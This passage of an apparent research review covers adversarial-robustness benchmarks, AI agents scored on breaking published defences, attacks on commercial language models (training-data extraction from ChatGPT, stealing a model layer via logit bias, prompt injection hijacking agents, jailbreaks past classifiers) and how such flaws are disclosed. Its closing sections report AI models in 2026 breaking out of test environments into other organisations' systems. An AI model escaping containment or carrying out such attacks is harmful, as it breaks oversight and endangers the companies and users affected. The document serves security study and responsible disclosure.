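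Croce and colleagues also found a case that AutoAttack got wrong. The designers of one defence, which keeps only the largest signals inside the network, had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The organisers were suspicious of this result mainly because Square Attack, which can't see inside the network, had lowered the score by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one brought the accuracy down to 7.4%. Tramèr's team, working by hand, reduced the accuracy of the same type of defence almost to zero. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

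Others have complained that the test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that at the standard limit, even simple detectors catch almost all of the pictures AutoAttack alters, so the attack would rarely succeed in practice. The attack also becomes less effective on larger pictures. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, whereas an attacker who knew about one would try to evade it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods by designing attacks specifically to evade them. Detecting a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop a real attacker.

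### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

If *A* is the set of attacks in a benchmark, and *a*(*x*) is the altered picture that attack *a* produces from *x*, the score is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Adding an attack to *A* can lower this score but never raise it, so the score is at least as high as the model's accuracy against an attacker who can make any change within the limit.

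Competition widens the gap between benchmark scores and true robustness. Suppose 20 groups each modify a network whose true robust accuracy is 50%, and none of the modifications helps. If each has an independent 5% chance of accidentally disrupting the benchmark's attacks, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, and that group goes to the top of the table. Held-out test data, the usual guard against lucky results, doesn't help here because only the images are new, and everybody has been designing against the same attacks.

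Researchers were still relying on fixed attacks in 2026. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a draft released for comment, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect intrusions, the problem that the Berkeley group had started with twenty years earlier. They concluded that small, shallow networks can resist attack without any added defence. They measured robustness with the fast gradient sign method and two multi-step versions of it, which they described as a theoretical worst case. All three attacks follow the gradient, or slope, of the network's error, so they all fail if it vanishes. The conclusion may be right, but an attack that doesn't use gradients would test it better. elShehaby and Matrawy also acknowledged that outsiders can't normally see or query an intrusion detector, and argued that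 a network that survives an attacker with such access should do better against a realistic one. That argument holds only if the three attacks are close to the strongest that an attacker with such access could make.

### Tests for language models

Fixed tests are even less reliable for language models, because an attacker can write anything and no test can cover every possibility. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, each give testers a shared list of harmful requests and a standard way to judge the replies. If teams don't judge replies the same way, one may count a reply as a success because the model didn't refuse, while another counts it only if the instructions would work, so their attack success rates aren't comparable.

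AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests AI agents against prompt injection by giving them realistic jobs, such as handling email, in a hostile environment. An agent that ignored every message would resist all injections but be useless, so a test like this has to measure both whether the agent does its job and whether it obeys the attacker.

The shared list of requests covers what an attacker might want, but a shared list of jailbreaks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer collects 200 published jailbreaks and builds a filter that recognises their wording. The attack success rate on that list falls to zero, but an attacker who rewrites one of them may get through at once. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025 failed in much this way. Benchmarks can reduce the problem by fixing the requests and the judge while letting testers bring new attacks,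 but two defences are then comparable only if the testers tried equally hard to break both.

### Scoring the attacker instead

Benchmarks usually score defences, but *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fixes the defences and scores whoever attacks them. Its purpose was to test whether a language model could do the work of a researcher who breaks defences. Tramèr, who had doubted in 2020 that a program could replace that researcher, was on the team.

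They used a simple classifier, then GPT-4o, to narrow 612,495 papers to 1,652 that might describe defences against adversarial examples. They then picked 211 by hand that were different from one another and came with code. Most of the code wouldn't run after a few hours' effort, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers, to which they added 24 short, easy-to-read rewritten defences from a Google self-study course.

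For each defence, an AI agent receives the code, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level. A high score would mean that the agent had done the actual research task rather than answered quiz questions about security.

General coding agents broke none of the 75. The team then built an agent that works through four stages, following the way a person would attack a defence. These are the results on the 51 real defences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on that group:

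| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Get the defence to classify a picture | 31 |
| Obtain a usable slope through the whole defence | 22 |
| Fool it with a one-step attack | 13 |
| Break it with a multi-step attack | 11 |

Of the 51 attempts, 29 failed before any attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Where a defence masked its gradients, the agent sometimes got a nonzero gradient that didn't point in a useful direction, and never worked out how to fix it. Athalye's team had found this problem easy to get past once they knew the cause.

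The course exercises were much easier than the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real defences, though one caption gives 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises (54%), so the ranking of the two models depends on the group of defences. Many security benchmarks for AI consist of puzzles like these exercises, and a good score on them may not carry over to messy code.

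The models in these tests date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. By the summer of 2026, organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos models to find thousands of flaws in ordinary software. A newer model may also have been trained on papers showing how to break some of these defences. Carlini and colleagues found that giving the agent such a paper hardly helped at the time, but a more capable model could make better use of it. They proposed adding new defences to the benchmark as people publish them.

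### What real attackers do

A benchmark may accurately measure how models perform against its chosen attacker and still be of little use if nobody attacks that way. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented interviews and survey answers from practitioners, some of whom had asked why they should protect their models. Attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out to check that claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

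The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers had known for decades.

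This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The company supplied pages that its detector was unsure about, so the sample would miss a page from a skilled attacker who had made the detector confident that it was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove the claim in their title, and want better forensic methods for recognising adversarial examples.

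Their other cases show what a score for a single model leaves out. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning. The early layers stop attacks that depend on sending many attempts, and the spammer gets no immediate answer to learn from. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing pages.

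Apruzzese and colleagues also read the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time, although security researchers teach students to compare the price of a lock with the value of what it protects. Microsoft's red team similarly concluded from its own work that attackers rarely need gradients.

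### How far the standard attacker matches real systems

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could get at in one of their projects. Only 4.1%, about 11 people, described a system open to a white-box attack by outsiders. The figure rose to 34.6% for black-box attacks. The researchers then compared the number of queries that the systems allowed with the number that published black-box attacks need:

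| Queries an outsider may make | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range that is rare in practice, since most systems allow either very few queries or unlimited queries. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and about 24% of the practitioners allowed at least 1,000, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The researchers make the same point about attacks that copy a model.

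The 4.1% may also understate the value of white-box tests. The survey asked about access for third parties, so it doesn't count access by employees or through stolen models. Almost half the practitioners said they took a model from someone else and trained it further. An attacker who can download the same starting model could use it to build adversarial examples that may also fool the retrained one. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through social media, online groups and personal contacts. About a quarter of the participants also left questions unanswered.

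### The case for keeping the scoreboards

A white-box attack can stand in for attackers who don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who changes a file at random, keeps the version that does best against the detector and repeats. A gradient attack searches in much the same way, but uses the gradient to find promising changes. A network that withstands a strong gradient attack should usually withstand this cruder search too, provided both attackers face the same limit on changes. The score doesn't measure resistance to attackers who ignore the limit, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

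Low scores are more informative than high ones. If AutoAttack cuts a defence's accuracy from 50% to 1%, it has produced pictures that fool the network, which disproves the designers' original claim whether or not a real attacker would make such pictures. The two conference papers that score under 0.3% in the table above had passed peer review. A reader can now find such a failure by running a program, without rebuilding the defence or knowing how to design an attack.

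Shared networks also help people who develop attacks. Before RobustBench, they usually tested new methods on the same few well-known defences, including the one from Madry's group. On that network, the best and second-best attacks in the table differed by only 0.03 points, too little to show which was better in general. RobustBench offers more than 80 networks that anyone can download, so an attack that happens to suit one of them no longer looks like a general advance.

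Adaptive attacks give stronger evidence than automatic tests, but there are thousands of papers on adversarial examples and only a few people who are very good at breaking defences. An earlier site, RobustML, listed designers' claims and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues found that volunteers did so too rarely for the site to keep up with the field. An automatic test can at least rule out the weakest claims and leave the experts more time for the rest.

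## Disclosure: telling the vendor before the public

Anyone who breaks a defence from a conference paper can usually publish straight away, because few people depend on it. Publishing an attack on a product needs more care. By late 2023 OpenAI said ChatGPT had a hundred million weekly users, and a criminal could have tried a published attack on it the same day. Security researchers already had a procedure for such flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

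### How the procedure works for software

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into stages, which usually run as follows:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report. If necessary, the finder can also go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The vendor's staff check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is.
3. The vendor prepares and tests a patch, and the finder confirms that it works.
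4. The finder and the vendor publish a description of the flaw and the fix.
5. The people who run the software install the patch.

A vendor with no deadline may never reach step 4. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore sets a 90-day deadline. Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 January. If the vendor releases a patch on 1 February, the team publishes the details 30 days later, on 3 March, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by 1 April, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has promised one within 14 days, in which case the details come out by 1 May.

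Before Project Zero, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Waiting is dangerous because attackers regularly find the same flaws independently. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90-day deadline and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and they include no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, though the team saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years. Google has extended the deadline in only ten cases. The longest wait, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that were harder to fix than flaws in software.

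Even a prompt patch may not reach users quickly. A chip maker can fix its own code months before a phone maker builds the fix into a phone. Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025 that Willis (2025) introduced. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces that it has done so and to whom, without giving details. The deadline hasn't changed. The public list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* includes a flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

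### The training data in ChatGPT, 2023

Researchers who came from security brought the habit of telling vendors first to machine learning early. In 2016 Papernot's group reported its attacks to all three companies whose classifiers it had fooled. By 2023 some of the same companies were selling language models to the public, and attacks could do more harm.

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a Google researcher, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed ChatGPT responding strangely to one kind of prompt. According to the team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, he and his colleagues didn't understand what they had seen until 31 July, when they compared the output with a public collection of text and found long passages in both, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data. One reply contained a real person's email address and phone number. The team sent OpenAI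 a draft of its paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that by then the researchers had spent about $200 on queries and recovered over ten thousand training examples. The ChatGPT attack worked on only one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. But the team had also measured how much other models memorise, so it sent drafts to the makers of the study's openly available models, including LLaMA and Mistral.

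OpenAI blocked the prompt, and ChatGPT refused it when a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. A reporter for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* still got it to work on a version of the model that Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud. A hosted model should be much quicker to repair than a phone because customers have nothing to install, but Microsoft was also serving the model and OpenAI's block hadn't reached Microsoft's version.

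The researchers doubted that a block was enough. They distinguished an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter can stop the exploit by rejecting that type of prompt, but the vulnerability remains, because the model has memorised part of its training data and its later training as an assistant only hides this. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, so blocking only the 2023 prompt would not have solved the problem.

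### Part of a production model, 2024

The next flaw was easier to fix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that a customer could recover the last layer of some commercial language models by sending ordinary queries through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model. This cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models, and they estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

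According to a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had known of the method since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised that the attack would work on commercial services. It tested the idea in November. In December it wrote to every service it knew to be vulnerable, and to several that weren't, in case someone found a variation that affected them. Google changed its interface after the 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month.

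The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models. OpenAI then confirmed that the results were correct, and the team deleted the data. One of the 14 co-authors worked at OpenAI. Under the disclosure agreement, the researchers left out the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, so readers have to trust them and OpenAI that the figure was correct.

Both companies responded by restricting how customers could combine two features, one that made particular words more or less likely and one that showed the resulting probabilities. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers worked out that they could still influence which words the model chose, but the probabilities they received no longer reflected that influence. One customer who had relied on the old behaviour asked for a workaround. The change made the attack considerably more expensive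 but did not rule it out. Anthropic had never offered the feature, so it had nothing to fix.

In both cases a vendor could reduce the danger by changing a filter or the interface around the model. The companies also already knew Carlini and colleagues as researchers. An unknown researcher with a flaw that was harder to fix might have been received differently.

### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked how outsiders could report flaws to 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public way to do so at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave little more than a contact address.

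Only 48 of the companies, 18% of the total, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded different types of flaw. This is a selection:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
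| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small (the 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples comes from five mentions), but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or let someone copy a valuable model, and are much less willing to accept ones showing that a model produced output it shouldn't have.

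Another 115 companies accepted reports, but their own policies didn't mention AI. Researchers can't tell in advance how such a company will treat a prompt injection. Some do fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, though its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues read only published policies, so they may have missed private bounties and internal testing.

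Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 319 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a leak that a company quietly repairs. They don't argue that vendors should pay for these reports, and point out that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The analogy is imperfect, because a chatbot may write the letter itself.

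### Why model flaws fit the procedure badly

A deadline speeds up a repair that the vendor knows how to make, but many model flaws have no known fix. OpenAI told researchers that model safety issues are a poor fit for bug bounties because they aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly, and Google warns in its policy that preventing jailbreaks altogether may be "completely infeasible". When the 90 days run out, a researcher who has found such a flaw has to choose between publishing an attack that still works and keeping quiet indefinitely.

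Project Zero faces the same choice with its few unfixed flaws and publishes them. It argues that this helps attackers very little, because each report usually covers one part of an exploit chain, and turning that part into a working attack takes skill and money. The argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak, which is often a complete attack that anyone can paste into a chat window. Someone who finds a jailbreak could describe the weakness and withhold the working prompt, much as Carlini's team withheld the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, but other researchers would then find it harder to check the claim.

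Confirming a flaw is also harder when it appears only sometimes. Five companies in the study excluded AI flaws that researchers can't reproduce reliably. If a message hijacks an assistant one time in ten, an engineer who tries it a few times may see nothing wrong and close the report. The engineer may also be testing a different setup from the one the researcher used. Customers reach Anthropic's Claude through its website, its API and other companies' products, in several versions and modes, and most reporting forms ask only for the name of the model.

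Finders also need permission to test a commercial language model, because it runs on the company's machines and testing it means attacking a live service. Someone looking for a flaw in a word processor can instead attack a copy on their own computer. A safe harbour, which promises researchers who follow the rules some protection from legal action, appears in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others.

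Several companies may share a flaw, since models learn from similar data and an attack on one often works on another. Gu's *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* describes a leak that affected a number of providers. The researchers told each affected provider in October 2024 and waited 60 days, during which several made changes. This worked because the researchers knew whom to tell and contacted them all themselves. But when Boucher and colleagues reported that invisible characters could mislead several companies' language products, they got little response, and most of the vendors didn't fix the problem at the time.

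### FLARE-AI: one report for many companies

In June 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues proposed a common reporting system for AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three let people report anonymously. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and Longpre and colleagues say this is partly why many jailbreaks go straight onto social media.

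They then consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a form that starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already harmed anyone?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the finder answers "yes" to the last question, the site ends the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities. Possessing such material may be illegal even as evidence, and only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance about it. The site uses the other two answers to choose the next questions. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30 fields. The finder can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. If the report names a particular model, the site suggests which organisations to notify. The site keeps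 no copy by default.

This would have saved Gu's team some work, but it conflicts with Project Zero's experience. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because sharing under a promise of secrecy has led to leaks and slower patches. A report sent to twelve companies can leak from any of them, and one company's fix may reveal the flaw in the others' products. Longpre and colleagues recognise that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is partly why the site doesn't store reports. The form delivers a report to the companies, but somebody still has to get them to agree on a publication date. Longpre and colleagues had tried the form with security researchers, who used it to report flaws they had found earlier, but had not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them faster.

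### Bounties for safety flaws in 2026

Piao and colleagues found that OpenAI took reports about its models' behaviour through a separate channel that paid nothing. In March 2026 the company began paying for some of them through its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which covers abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as text from an attacker that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), a hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. That excludes the attack described above that works one time in ten, which could do great damage if sent to a million people.

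OpenAI may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them, SecurityWeek reported. Under the second condition, a researcher who finds a harmful flaw that nobody can patch may earn nothing, even if it is more serious than one that can be fixed.

Another type of bounty pays people to defeat a safeguard, whether or not the flaw can be patched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology safety questions. Anthropic runs a continuing programme through HackerOne for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists among its aims giving people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. The company raised its maximum reward from $15,000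 in *Model safety bug bounty*, an earlier invitation-only scheme, to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

These programmes accept some jailbreaks of the kind that Piao's table lists as excluded, but the company chooses the target. Anthropic wants universal jailbreaks, and the bio bounty covered one model in one product. Someone who finds a different kind of failure has to report it through another channel, which may not accept it.

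### The case for publishing at once

Machine learning researchers normally post a paper, and often its code, as soon as they finish. For most work on adversarial examples this harmed nobody, since the targets were research models with no users. Publishing also let defenders run the attacks on their own networks and let other researchers check whether a claimed success was real.

Supporters of openness can also argue that secrecy mostly hurts defenders. Attackers study a vendor's patches to find the flaws they fix, as Project Zero has found, and few defenders have time to do the same. Publication also puts pressure on companies. The team that extracted ChatGPT's training data told 404 Media's readers, in effect, that publishing was safe once OpenAI had acted and would draw needed attention to the problem. Delaying publication achieves less for models that anyone can download, because the maker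 can't patch copies that people already have. Carlini, who left Google DeepMind after disputes over permission to publish, also favors openness.

Security researchers mostly share that view. Project Zero publishes technical details and usually a demonstration of the attack, because it wants other people to learn from them. It departs from machine learning's custom by giving the vendor 90 days first. In a field where a rival may post the same result next week, a researcher who waits that long can lose credit for a discovery. Announcing immediately that a report exists, as Project Zero now does, might let a researcher establish a date without helping attackers, but even a vague description of a prompt-based attack could be enough for someone to guess it.

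The case for immediate publication is weakest when a short prompt works against a product that millions of people use and the company can block it within weeks. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT were in that situation. They waited before publishing everything, which delayed their findings by three months but gave OpenAI time to act. If a company has been told and does nothing, the case for publishing gets stronger every month, as it does with ordinary software.

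### When the company is the first to know

In all these cases an outsider finds a flaw and can threaten to publish it. In the summer of 2026, however, the companies themselves had the information, after AI models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) responded to these failures in October. By the middle of the month it had 420 signatories from both fields, including Battista Biggio of the Cagliari group, the cryptographer Dan Boneh and the machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yarin Gal.

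The signatories make three requests. Organisations that build or test models with hacking abilities should contain them much more securely and, at first, keep them disconnected from the internet. Governments and experts should help set up an international body to write standards for safe testing and keep a record of containment failures. Organisations should have to report every security incident of this kind to that body, which would eventually make the reports public so researchers can learn from them.

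A delay makes sense here, as in ordinary disclosure, because an account of how a model got into a company's network may show a criminal the way in. The harder problem is that companies may not know what there is to report. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old test records after OpenAI's announcement. The letter also doesn't explain who would penalise a company that kept quiet, and it sets no deadline. Project Zero's researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, and their experience suggests that "eventually" would need a date.
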